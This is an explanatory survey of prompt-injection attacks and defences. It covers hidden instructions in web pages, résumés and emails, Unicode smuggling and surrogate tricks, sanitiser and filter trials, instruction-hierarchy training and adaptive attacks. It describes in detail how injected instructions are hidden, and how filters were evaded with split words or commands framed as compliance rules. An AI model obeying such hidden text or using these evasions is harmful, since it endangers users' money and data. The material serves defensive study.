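The instruction appeared in text positioned off the visible page and in JSON-LD, a format for describing websites to search engines. Zscaler, a security company, suggests that agents may trust such structured descriptions more than ordinary page text, but reports no test of this.

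Zscaler built an agent with a web browser and a payment tool, then tested it on 26 models, using no real money. Four models paid: two versions of Llama 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Zscaler set no spending limit so that it could measure the greatest possible exposure.

These four failures don't necessarily show that the hidden text worked. The page also showed the payment options to human visitors, so an agent might have paid after reading only the visible content. Zscaler doesn't report testing the same page without the hidden instructions. The attacker's cryptocurrency account had received payments, but for larger amounts than this page requested, so they may have come from earlier scams.

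The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text told models to ignore their previous directions and treat the fake site as the official one. Zscaler asked the 26 models to identify trustworthy DeBank sites under three conditions:

| Information given to the model | Models that trusted the fake site |
|---|---|
| Fake site and official site | None |
| Fake site and other sources, without the official site | GPT-5.4 |
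| Fake site alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

No model chose the fake site when it also had the genuine one, so an agent that looks up a second source may be much safer. The individual failures are less informative because Zscaler doesn't say how many times it ran each model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed with the fake site alone, but GPT-5.4 failed only when it had more information, which could be due to chance.

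### Hidden text in résumés

Job applicants have much the same motive for hiding text as the researchers who hid requests for praise in their papers. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruiting software company. Their detector looked for text that a person would probably not notice in a PDF, such as tiny letters or letters in the background colour. They then used a language model to classify whether the text was an attempt to manipulate screening.

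The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%, but more than 90% of these contained no instruction to the model. Most of those had hidden lists of skills, and others had made-up experience or requirements copied from a job advertisement. Based on the shares for the study's two sets of résumés, about 140 contained an instruction, or roughly one in 1,400 of all the résumés.

Hidden keywords also predate language models. In the set covering 2019 to 2025, 0.6% to 0.8% of résumés contained hidden text in the years up to 2023, probably to influence simpler keyword searches. The share rose to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025.

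Zhang and colleagues emphasise the recent increase, but in this longer set it had disappeared by the end of 2025. In the other set, the estimated number of altered résumés kept growing because hireEZ was receiving more résumés overall.

They also describe 1% as a lower bound, but the true share could be somewhat below 1% or well above it. Their manual checks suggest that about 14% of the detector's flags were false alarms. To look for missed cases, they examined 100 résumés that two detectors had passed, and found no hidden text. But if 3% of the passed résumés had contained hidden text, a sample of 100 would still have included none about 5% of the time.

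General-purpose detectors did badly on these résumés. PromptGuard found 5% of the altered ones and PromptArmor found 7%, probably because a hidden list of programming languages doesn't look like an attack. DataSentinel found 87%, but more than 99% of its alarms were false. To find the hidden text, a detector has to compare the text in the PDF with the text on the visible page.

Zhang and colleagues had no data on who got an interview, so they couldn't tell whether hidden text helped applicants. In experiments with invented résumés, *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) found that an injection could raise an applicant's ranking, but that the advantage shrank as more applicants used one. When most or all applicants used injections, no one benefited consistently.

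### Tag characters in phishing emails

In September 2026, Microsoft described the largest known use of tag characters in email, a phishing campaign it had found while looking for hidden instructions to AI systems. The emails advertised business loans, and the senders had inserted an invisible tag character in the middle of words such as "funding" so that email filters wouldn't match them. The campaign probably wasn't aimed at language-model assistants.

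Microsoft's search for tag characters matched about 21,000 messages on February 8, 2026, and more than 1.3 million the next day. The campaign peaked at 2.37 million messages on February 26 and continued at high volume until mid-May. Microsoft found no hidden instructions in the sample it examined.

The trick apparently didn't help the senders much against Microsoft. More than 99% of the messages triggered defences that didn't depend on detecting the tag characters, such as checks on the sender's reputation.

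Microsoft also found messages containing tag characters before the campaign. Its first search kept flagging the emoji flags of England, Scotland and Wales, which legitimately use these characters. After it excluded the flags, most of the remaining matches came from email security systems, mailbox providers, and researchers who were forwarding or testing such messages. This is some evidence that attackers rarely used tag characters to send instructions to AI assistants by email, at least in the mail Microsoft could observe. This evidence doesn't cover other invisible characters, such as zero-width ones.

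### What attackers try and what benchmarks test

If attackers prefer methods that standard tests omit, a model's score on those tests may make it look safer than it is. Damianakis and Psounis compared 4,663 attack templates from research benchmarks with a sample of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a contest in which people attacked a simulated email assistant. The contestants could adapt to the assistant's defences, which included filters and a language model that judged suspicious messages.

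The table shows how many attacks in each group used three methods. It also includes the 13 disclosed incidents, converted to percentages for comparison.

| Method | Benchmarks | Contest | Disclosed incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 76% | 38% (5 of 13) |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 69% | 8% (1 of 13) |
| Social engineering | 29% | 67% | 15% (2 of 13) |

Structural spoofing means imitating the trusted format of a conversation, for example with a fake role tag or tool result. Obfuscation means changing the form of an instruction while keeping its meaning. It includes encodings, altered characters, translation and unusual wording, so the contest figure doesn't mean that 69% of the attacks used an encoding. Social engineering here means giving the model a reason to comply, such as a claim of authority.

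The benchmark column depends heavily on Agent Security Bench, which supplied 2,000 of the templates, almost none of which use obfuscation. Without it, the obfuscation figure would rise to about 9%, still far below the contest's. The gap in structural spoofing varies more between benchmarks, since 94% of AgentDojo's 36 templates used it, compared with 20% of InjecAgent's. Neither of these two benchmarks contains much obfuscation.

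The disclosed incidents resemble the benchmarks more than the contest. Thirteen incidents are too few for precise percentages, and researchers may be more likely to publish attacks that are easy to explain. Damianakis and Psounis also leave out text that attackers hid only from human readers, such as white text or HTML comments, because they classify such hiding as a delivery method.

The contestants' defences may explain the rest of the difference. Attackers have a reason to disguise an instruction when they face a filter, but a plain instruction may be enough against a product without one. If so, attacks on products could start to resemble those in the contest as companies add more defences. Developers who already use filters should probably give more weight to the contest results.

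These percentages describe the attacks people tried, whether or not they worked. Across LLMail-Inject and another contest, about 2% of distinct submissions achieved their goal. A determined attacker's chance of success differs from this rate because one person can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance, 35 attempts would give about a 50% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker can learn from each failure or keep repeating an approach that can't work.

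### How often attacks succeed

Published cases are a poor guide to success rates, because researchers usually report the attacks that worked. A web search is also a poor guide, because it finds instructions without showing whether any agent read or followed them.

Khodayari tried to fill this gap by giving 13 models 100 of the injections from the scan and asking them to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of trials with plain text, 1.1% with HTML and 0.2% with the server's complete response.

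The models also failed to produce a usable answer in about a fifth of the HTML trials and a quarter of the complete-response trials, mainly because the pages were too long. These failures explain only a small part of the difference from plain text, since a shorter format that preserved the page's structure had few of them but the same 1.1% success rate as HTML.

The test itself could explain part of the low rate for plain text. Extracting a page's text removes HTTP headers and usually comments, so an injection in either place might never have reached the model. In six replies, the model recognised the injection but still complied with it.

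By a very rough estimate from the scan and these trials, an agent reading random pages from the archive as plain text would follow an injected instruction once in every three million pages. Many of those instructions would only make it return random numbers or change its tone.

But agents don't choose pages at random, and attackers can try to attract them, as the fake Python documentation did through search results. An attacker can also email a particular person whose assistant has access to valuable data. That person's risk depends much more on whether the assistant would obey the email than on the average risk across the web. Companies that run agents could estimate the real success rate from their own logs by counting how often an injected instruction led to an action the user hadn't requested.

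## Trials of reducing input to a standard form

When the makers of Amp and Amazon Q Developer dealt with hidden characters in their software, they were doing one part of canonicalisation. A fuller version has six operations, which software can run in this order before it checks the text or gives it to a model:

| Operation | Removes | Leaves | Can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode the bytes once, using the declared encoding | Disagreement about which characters the bytes represent | Base64 and other encodings written inside the text | Text with a wrong declaration |
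| Normalise | Alternative spellings of é and, in some forms, full-width letters | Invisible characters, Cyrillic look-alikes | Distinctions such as 10² and 102, in some forms |
| Remove invisible characters | Tag characters, zero-width codes, variation selectors | All visible text | Some emoji, Persian and Indic scripts |
| Map look-alike letters | A Cyrillic а inside an English word | Misspellings, translations | Genuine Russian or Greek, and some digits |
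| Keep only displayed text | HTML comments, off-screen text | Visible instructions | Image descriptions and other aids for blind users |
| Rewrite or filter the content | Sentences that look like commands to an AI | Commands disguised as facts or as part of the task | Legitimate instructions, such as a to-do list |

The first operation handles only the outermost encoding. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), which is about AI agents that make payments, reports that one input scanner caught look-alike characters, zero-width characters and HTML codes but missed commands written in Base64 or in the percent codes used in web addresses. Attackers can also put one encoding inside another. To catch that, the scanner would have to keep decoding until nothing changed, checking the text at every level. The scanner already raised false alarms on 12% of a deliberately varied set of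 harmless texts, and more decoding would give it more text to misjudge.

### What normalisation keeps

Unicode defines four normalisation forms. The letter é can be encoded as a single character or as e followed by a combining accent. NFC converts both to the single character, and NFD converts both to the separate letter and accent. NFKC and NFKD also replace variants such as full-width letters with their ordinary equivalents.

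All four Unicode normalisation forms keep tag characters, zero-width spaces and variation selectors. Normalisation replaces a character only if the Unicode standard lists an equivalent for it, and tag characters have none. A developer who only normalises the text therefore passes on any message hidden in these characters. A related Unicode operation, NFKC_Casefold, deletes them, but it also converts the text to lower case because it is meant for comparing names.

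Unicode's mapping for look-alike characters, called a skeleton, has a similar limit. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026), a study of hidden watermarks, notes that the skeleton mapping it tested keeps invisible characters. Skeletons are also for comparison only. They turn the digits 10 into the letters lO, which would corrupt the numbers in an invoice. A safer rule is to replace Cyrillic look-alikes only when they occur inside a word of Latin letters.

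### Why one pass can fail

AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, shows how deleting tag characters can create a new one. The programming language Java stores each tag character as two units, called a high surrogate and a low surrogate. Suppose an attacker sends two high surrogates followed by two low ones:

1. The program reads the middle two units as a tag character and the outer two as strays.
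2. It deletes the tag character.
3. The two strays are now next to each other, and together they form a tag character.

AWS's solution repeats the deletion until a pass changes nothing, and also deletes stray surrogates. Python doesn't join stray surrogates in this way, so one pass is enough there. In Java, deleting them in the same pass would be enough to stop this particular trick, but repeating the deletion takes little compute and protects against mistakes in the rule.

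AWS's Java code tests only the last 16 bits of a code point to detect surrogates, so it also mistakenly deletes 2,048 rare Chinese characters, from U+2D800 to U+2DFFF.

Repetition also matters when filtering words, because deleting "cat" once from "cacatt" leaves "cat". It matters too when one operation undoes or enables another. A harmless example is a string that looks roughly like "café" but contains a full-width c, a Cyrillic а, a zero-width space between the e and its accent, and the word "hi" in tag characters.

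| After this step | Code points (hexadecimal) | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Decode 20 bytes as UTF-8 | FF43 0430 0066 0065 200B 0301 E0068 E0069 | 8 |
| Normalise with NFKC | 0063 0430 0066 0065 200B 0301 E0068 E0069 | 8 |
| Remove invisible characters | 0063 0430 0066 0065 0301 | 5 |
| Map look-alikes | 0063 0061 0066 0065 0301 | 5 |
| Normalise again | 0063 0061 0066 00E9 | 4 |

The first normalisation fixed the c but couldn't combine the e with its accent, because the zero-width space separated them. A program that stopped after one pass would have produced a "café" that didn't match the usual spelling. Another full pass changes nothing, so the program can stop.

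The order of operations can cause trouble even in careful software. *enclawed* (2026) describes a security layer for AI assistants that cleans text in five steps. The third step deletes several zero-width characters, but the fifth inserts one of these before any row of three backticks so that the text can't close the quoted block around it. Any later cleaning step would delete the inserted character and let the text close the block. The third step also fails to delete tag characters.

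### Damage to ordinary text

The flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales each consist of a black flag, five tag letters and a closing tag. If software deletes the tags, the model receives a plain black flag. Cisco publishes a filter that has this side effect. It also publishes a detection rule that ignores small numbers of tag characters. One flag wouldn't trigger the rule, but two might, because they contain 12 tag characters. A more precise filter would keep tag characters only where they spell one of these three flags.

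Zero-width characters have more legitimate uses. The zero-width joiner combines several emoji into one, so without it the emoji of a woman at a computer becomes a woman followed by a computer. Persian uses the zero-width non-joiner to stop neighbouring letters from connecting, and the same six letters can mean "a letter" with it and "names" without it. In Sinhala, the "Sri" in "Sri Lanka" needs a joiner to look right.

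Graves therefore recommends removing only the patterns that hidden messages use, not every zero-width character. A single non-joiner between two Persian letters is normal, while 96 zero-width characters in an English sentence are not. This rule is harder to write, and an attacker could try to stay under its limit by spreading a message thinly through a long text. A service that handles only English could delete all zero-width characters, though this would break some emoji.

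### A trial on web pages

*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) reports the best before-and-after test of the operations that take less compute. The researchers built 6,200 pages resembling social media posts and put instructions in five places, including invisible text and the labels that web pages provide for screen readers. A search program then retrieved pages, and open models used them to answer questions. In every condition, the researchers prompted the models not to follow instructions in the pages.

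One defence cleaned the HTML by removing hidden elements and risky attributes. Another applied NFKC Unicode normalisation and deleted control characters. "All defences" used both, plus a rule that every sentence of the answer must cite the retrieved text. The figures are attack success rates.

| Location of the instruction | No defence | HTML cleaning | Unicode cleaning | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
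| Hidden HTML elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text positioned off the screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Screen-reader labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

Each of the two kinds of cleaning worked on the hiding place it targeted and did almost nothing elsewhere, and neither helped with screen-reader labels. NFKC keeps zero-width characters, so the fall from 23.2% to 7.8% must come mostly from the deletion step, although Guo and Wei call the whole defence normalisation.

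The table doesn't show HTML and Unicode cleaning together without the citation rule. If each had its usual effect, the average success rate would be about 10%, so the citation rule probably cut the remaining rate by roughly half. That rule isn't canonicalisation, and it suits a system that answers questions better than an agent that takes actions.

HTML cleaning added only 31 milliseconds to a typical response of about one second, and Unicode cleaning added 5. Using both reduced the share of questions the system could answer by only about two percentage points.

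Adapting the injected instructions to get past the defences raised the attack success rate on 2,350 real web pages from 22.7% to 28.9% with no defence, from 12.0% to 15.8% with HTML cleaning, and from 4.3% to 5.4% with all the defences combined. The increases are small, but Guo and Wei did not test attackers who know the system's full prompt, leaving that to future work.

### Rules that fit the attacks their authors had in mind

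A sanitiser's test results depend heavily on which attacks its developers knew about. In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) measured this on Laya, a small open model that reads a text and chooses one of several named options. Laya writes no text, so an attacker can only change its choice, and the results may not carry over to chatbots.

They wrote two sanitisers. They designed the first using four families of attack and fixed its code before testing any others. They wrote the second with the whole list of attack families in mind. These are the results for one fine-tuned version of Laya:

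| Attack | No defence | First sanitiser | Second sanitiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected sentences the first was built for | 22.9% | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| New injected sentences | 36.8% | 27.0% | 15.5% |
| New Unicode tricks | 34.9% | 23.7% | 1.5% |
| Best of 34 attack texts for each item | 87.0% | 84.2% | 54.0% |

A Unicode trick counted as successful if it made the model miss a question it would otherwise have answered correctly. Most of these edits contained no instruction. Putting a zero-width space after every character made the model lose 72% of its correct answers, while hiding text in tag characters made it lose less than 3%. Removing such characters is therefore worthwhile even when nobody is trying to give the model commands.

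The second sanitiser shows that character cleaning can work well when developers know what to remove, which is possible because Unicode has a fixed list of characters. This sanitiser did much worse on sentences, which have no such list. An attacker who could try all 34 texts and keep the best still succeeded on more than half of the items, and the first sanitiser barely reduced that attacker's success rate.

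### Filters that remove instructions

Several research groups have trained models to remove injected sentences. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Yizhu Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to read the user's request and the untrusted data, then write out a clean copy of the data. (A different Wang led the study of role separation.) They trained the filter on ordinary texts with a second, unrelated task inserted, and it had to reproduce everything except the insertion.

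Generating a copy of the text is riskier than deleting characters from it. Early versions of the filter sometimes invented an ending or repeated the text endlessly, and the researchers had to add training examples and a special end marker to stop this. They also found that the filter needs the user's request. A version that didn't receive the request reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 0% by deleting every sentence that resembled an instruction, including harmless ones that a user would want kept, for example when asking an agent about this week's to-do list.

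On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the finished filter cut the success rate of a standard attack from 42.2% to 0.2%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 79.4% of its tasks with the filter and 81.4% without it. The filter also did well against attacks addressed to it by name, with instructions to pass the injected text on as clean data.

DataFilter failed against an automated adaptive attack, in which a leading model was given knowledge of the defence and repeatedly rewrote the injection. The attack succeeded 100% of the time with no defence, 83% with DataFilter and 93% with PromptArmor, which asks a general-purpose model to find injections and then deletes them. Some of the successful injections were written to look like a necessary step in the user's task, the kind of text DataFilter had learned to keep.

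*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) instead deletes each token that its filter labels as part of an instruction aimed at an AI system, and leaves instructions to people alone. The filter is a small classifier that can't follow instructions, so an attacker has less chance of controlling it. On AgentDojo, the stronger of two versions reduced attack success from 34.7% to 3.5% with GPT-4o and from 16.0% to 0.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without attacks, task completion rose with GPT-4o and fell with Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 5 to 8 points, but much of that could be chance because there were only 97 tasks.

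When the data was program code, the filter reduced attack success only from 35.5% to 33.0%. It usually removed the instruction to add malicious code but left the malicious code in place.

Das and colleagues also invited experts to attack an email agent. The experts had the source code but not the filter's weights, and could see which parts of their emails the filter deleted. Their success rate was 34.4% without the filter and 2.8% with it. Two methods worked against the filter. One put punctuation inside important words, and the other, which succeeded once in 360 submissions, presented the command as a compliance rule for third parties. The researchers then retrained the filter on distorted text, and it stopped all the punctuation attacks that had worked before. The experts did not attack the retrained version.

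The 2.8% and 83% figures don't show that CommandSans is the safer filter, because one comes from people writing emails by hand and the other from a program that could search for much longer. The distinction CommandSans relies on also looks easy to exploit. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's filter by addressing its instructions to the human recipient, and Das and colleagues don't report testing that approach.

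Later proposals vary what the filter compares or where it acts:

- *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) removes sentences according to how they support or contradict the trusted instructions. It reports near-zero attack success on the attacks it tested.
- *CausalArmor* (2026) cleans only the passages that seem to have caused a suspicious tool call. It also hides the agent's earlier reasoning, because an agent that has already accepted an injection may repeat the attack after the injection is gone.
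- *SPILLWAY* (2026) uses fixed rules to delete forged turns and text that addresses the agent, and checks the targets of the agent's actions separately. One rule matches the template that a benchmark uses for its injections, which should make the scores on that benchmark look better than they would against a real attacker.

The same filter can also perform very differently from one test to another. PromptArmor held attack success to 2.5% or less against the four fixed attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on AgentDojo. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) tested it on models that wrote and answered questions about documents containing 17 types of injection. It was the worst of three filters there, and models with PromptArmor still followed the injected text 66.3% of the time.

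These filters can also damage professional documents. *PARSE* (2026) hypothesizes that CommandSans might mistake the "shall" in a contract for a command. The evidence of damage is firmer for filters that delete punctuation. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that removing the many characters an attacker could use as separators made attacks less successful but greatly reduced usefulness, because web addresses and file paths need the same characters.

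Another option is to paraphrase the data, which should weaken attacks that depend on exact wording or style. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, rewording sharply reduced the success of forged reasoning. But an accurate paraphrase of an email would keep any request for payment it contained.

### When the guard and the model read different text

A guard is a model or program that checks text on behalf of another model. The experts who put punctuation inside words split them into tokens that the guard didn't recognise as a command, but the agent's model still understood the words. Hackett and colleagues found the same kind of gap when they tested commercial guards with emoji and tag characters.

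Giving the guard and the model the same cleaned text is the first of the two conditions for a safe standard form, and it closes part of this gap. It can't close the whole gap, because the guard and the model may have different tokenizers and abilities. A small guard may be unable to decode a cipher that a large model decodes easily.

Schwarz proposes checking both the raw and the normalised text, logging every character the software drops, and testing whether the guard and the model tokenise text the same way. Checking both versions helps because normalisation can remove evidence of an attack. If the software deletes 200 tag characters from an email, a guard that receives only the normalised text can't detect that they were there. But a difference between the versions isn't proof of an attack, since Persian text and emoji also produce differences.

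*Broken-Token* (2025) treats a low number of characters per token as a warning sign of disguised text. Tokenizers learn from ordinary writing, so they break disguised text into many short tokens. The results from Laya fit this idea, because the edits that increased the number of tokens most also did the most harm. But a short hidden command would hardly change the average for a long web page, so software would need to measure small sections separately.

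Khan and P compared two views of the text in another way, by checking whether Laya's answer changed when they deleted the names of the options. This method scored 0.95 at detecting injected sentences but 0.46 at detecting character tricks, where guessing would score 0.5. They set the alarm threshold to give 5% false alarms, but the rate rose to 8% on unfamiliar kinds of data.

### Instructions in plain words

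Canonicalisation can block most encoding attacks, including those that use bytes with two readings, messages in tag or zero-width characters, and look-alike letters that defeat a word filter. Removing hidden HTML blocks a large share of another group. All of these attacks depend on an unusual form that software can remove.

A command in ordinary English is already in standard form, so the character rules leave it unchanged. Yang and colleagues tested software that deleted role markers from user messages, and the success rate of a plainly worded injection barely changed, from 62.5% to 62.2%. The rate for forged user turns fell from 99.9% to 74.6%, while the rate for misspelled markers, which the software didn't recognise, stayed at 93.0%.

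Deleting the markers also damaged legitimate text about them. On tasks that required copying, counting or editing markers, the model answered correctly 2.2% of the time when the markers were deleted, compared with 59.9% when Yang and colleagues' encoder kept them as ordinary text.

Character rules handle small changes of wording no better. Schwarz asked three models for a phishing email with the word "phishing" misspelled. Despite the misspelling, the models interpreted the request correctly in at least 99% of trials and wrote the email in 77% to 99%. Schwarz didn't test a correctly spelled version for comparison, so the misspelling may not be what got the request past the models' safety training.

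In Guo and Wei's trial, 49% of the attacks that still succeeded after cleaning were visible commands in the body of the page. A filter could remove these only by judging their meaning, which depends on what the user wants. For example, "please pay the attached invoice by Friday" may be fraud in one email and a legitimate request that the user opened the email to handle in another. The filter has to tell the two apart largely from text that the sender wrote.

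## Trials of separating instructions from data

The agent's software already records that the text came from an email. Channel separation relies on that record, so unlike a filter, it doesn't depend on judging the email's wording.

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares prompt injection to a flaw in early telephone networks, which sent control signals down the same line as the caller's voice. A 2,600-hertz tone signalled that the caller had hung up. A toy whistle from a cereal box happened to make the same tone, and people used it to get free calls. Telephone companies eventually fixed this by separating the control signals from the voice.

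Proposals for language models range from marks that a model may ignore to programs that the data can't rewrite.

### Marking the data in the prompt

The cheapest method changes only the prompt. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested three ways of marking untrusted text, each with a system prompt that explained the mark and told the model not to obey anything inside it:

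- **Delimiting** puts a symbol before and after the text.
- **Datamarking** replaces every space in the text with a symbol such as a caret.
- **Encoding** converts the whole text to Base64, which the model has to decode as it works.

The researchers wrote 1,000 documents that told the model to reply with a single keyword. With no defence, GPT-3.5 Turbo obeyed in roughly 50% to 60% of summarising tasks. Warning the model without marking the text barely helped, and delimiters cut the rate by about half. Datamarking cut it to 3.1% for summarising and 8.0% for answering questions. Encoding cut it to 0.0% for summarising and 1.8% for answering questions.

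Datamarking didn't reduce GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four ordinary language tests. Encoding reduced them considerably because the model made decoding mistakes, but GPT-4 performed well with encoded text.

An attacker who knows the method can easily copy the delimiters, or avoid the simplest form of datamarking by writing text without spaces. Hines and colleagues therefore suggest choosing a new random mark for every request and inserting it at random places. A five-character mark drawn from a set of 20 characters has $20^5$, or 3.2 million, possible values.

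A letter-shifting cipher is a bad choice of encoding because an attacker can write text that the cipher turns into a readable command. Base64 is harder to exploit because most English phrases, read as Base64, decode to bytes that aren't valid text. Hines and colleagues recommend Base64 because they consider it a one-way transformation, but anyone can reverse it.

Spotlighting may not work by telling the model where text came from. Google tested a version that inserts a marker every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger injections. If so, an attack without such phrases could still get through. Hines and colleagues compare their own method to telephone signals that share a line with the voice but use a different frequency,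 which keeps speech from being mistaken for a signal by accident but doesn't stop someone from imitating the signal deliberately.

### Training a model to obey one channel

Developers can also train a model to give marked text less authority. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) describes models without this training as treating every instruction as if it came from the most privileged part of an operating system. The paper's remedy was to train GPT-3.5 on invented conflicts between instructions at three levels of authority. According to Chen and colleagues, OpenAI then used the method in GPT-4o mini. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the method to five levels and penalises a violation more when it overrides a higher level.

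StruQ, which came a few months before OpenAI's method, has only two levels, prompt and data. A program places reserved tokens around the prompt and the data, and deletes anything in the data that would produce those tokens, repeating the deletion until nothing changes. A specially trained model then reads the result.

Half of the training examples are ordinary. In another quarter, the data also contains an unrelated instruction. In the last quarter, the data contains a fake reply followed by an unrelated instruction, with invented markers around them. Examples without any data stay unchanged. The model is always trained to ignore the extra instruction.

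Chen and colleagues tried to make two small models print a fixed word in 208 tasks:

| Attack | Llama 7B | With StruQ | Mistral 7B | With StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 12% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Fake reply with the genuine markers | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Fake reply with close imitations | 96% | 1% | 96% | 1% |
| Wording improved by another model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
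| Tokens chosen using the model's gradients | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

Training made little difference to how useful the answers were. An automated judge preferred the trained Llama's answers to a reference model's 67.6% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the untrained version. Mistral's rate fell from 80.0% to 78.7%.

StruQ resisted nearly every attack written by hand, including near-copies of its markers, but did much worse against attacks that a program had tailored to each task. The tests also left out harder near-copies. Chen and colleagues replaced the marker words with words close in meaning, whereas Zhan and colleagues later searched for tokens whose vectors were close to the reserved token's.

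SecAlign, a successor, gives the model a wrong answer to avoid as well as a right one to imitate. For an input $x$ containing an injection, $y_w$ is a reply to the real instruction and $y_l$ is a reply to the injected one. Training reduces

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

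where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls as the model becomes likelier than its frozen copy to give the right reply and less likely to give the wrong one.

*SecAlign* (2024) reports that its defence cut the success rate of the strongest attack it tested to 8% on Llama 3 8B without making the model less useful. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports that SecAlign stopped almost all the gradient-based attacks that had worked on StruQ, then tries to break both defences with attacks that exploit the model's architecture.

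*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) describes two changes that made the method practical for agents. The injection appears at a random place in the data, so the model can't learn to ignore one position. The model also writes both example replies itself, so training changes which instruction it follows without changing its writing style. The trained model takes no more compute to run than the original.

All these methods use examples to teach a model which channel to obey. They therefore share the weakness that Wang and colleagues found in role training, where the model learned shortcuts that happened to fit its examples.

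### Giving every token a role

A role marker appears only at the start of a message, and the model has to connect it with everything that follows. Some researchers have instead attached the role to every token.

Let $E(y)$ be the vector the model normally looks up for token $y$. Instructional segment embeddings, proposed by Wu and colleagues, add a second learned vector $s_r$ for the role $r$, so the model receives $E(y) + s_r$. ASIDE, which was tested partly with Zverev and colleagues' separation score, instead rotates the vectors of data tokens. It turns each pair of numbers in the vector by 90 degrees, so that $(3, 1)$ becomes $(-1, 3)$. The rotated vector is perpendicular to the original, so the model receives quite different inputs for the same word as an instruction and as data.

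*Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) adds such signals to later layers of the network too. Zhan and colleagues mention another design, which gives instructions and data incompatible sets of tokens.

An attacker can imitate wording and markers but can't write these signals, because the software assigns them according to where the text came from. If an email contains a perfect imitation of a user marker, each of its tokens still carries the signal for data. With ASIDE, even a genuine reserved token that slipped into the email would have a vector far from its usual one.

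Wang and colleagues tried position gaps, which are similar because the software also controls position numbers, but the gaps mark only the boundary between messages. Their mixed results show that a signal an attacker can't forge doesn't help much if the model gives it little weight.

Edelman and colleagues' experiments suggest testing all these designs by forging role markers in the data. They reviewed segment embeddings, position gaps and a design with separate streams. They note that the designs' developers reported better resistance to injection but never tested forged special tokens. Any advantage against such forgeries therefore remains theoretical.

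### Separate streams

*Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single sequence of messages with a separate stream for each role, like columns in a table. At every step, the model reads one row across all the streams and writes the next token in each of its own streams. This lets it start answering while the user is still typing, which was one of the main reasons for the design.

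Each stream has its own position numbers and its own learned vector, which is added to every token in the stream, as in segment embeddings. A token at step $t$ in any stream can use information from tokens before step $t$ in every other stream. The streams therefore label text by source but don't isolate it, so a command in the user's stream can still influence the reply.

For the security test, Su and colleagues trained two pairs of small models on the same examples, one of each pair with a single stream and the other with separate streams for the system prompt, the user and the reply. They used no examples of attacks. An attack in the user's stream succeeded if the reply broke the system's instruction:

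| Attack set | Qwen2.5-7B, one stream | Separate streams | Qwen3-4B, one stream | Separate streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorTrust | 75.6% | 54.8% | 74.6% | 47.1% |
| Gandalf | 97.6% | 96.2% | 98.8% | 95.7% |
| StruQ's indirect attacks | 76.0% | 42.2% | 80.7% | 41.9% |

The larger model followed ordinary instructions about as well with separate streams, and the smaller one did so better.

The design failed more than 40% of the time on most of these tests, so Su and colleagues go too far in concluding that separate streams prevent injected instructions from overriding the system. The improvement is still notable because the models had never trained on attacks. Separate streams could be combined with StruQ's training. One-way streams, which Su and colleagues leave to future work, might separate the text more firmly. The experiment had no tool stream, so it doesn't show how an agent would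 treat a stranger's email.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of the low rates above come from fixed attacks, which the defence's designers often knew in advance. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 defences with methods that could learn from failure. Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly target jailbreaks. The other ten were:

- spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text
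- StruQ and Meta SecAlign
- four filters: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor
- Data Sentinel and MELON, which run hidden checks for signs that the data has changed the model's task

The researchers used four kinds of attack and tested prompt-injection defences with three of them. In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly rewrote the injection, using the target's responses and another model's scores, for up to 800 queries per case. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a model made 32 series of five attempts per case and updated its weights as it went. In the third attack, a contest, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

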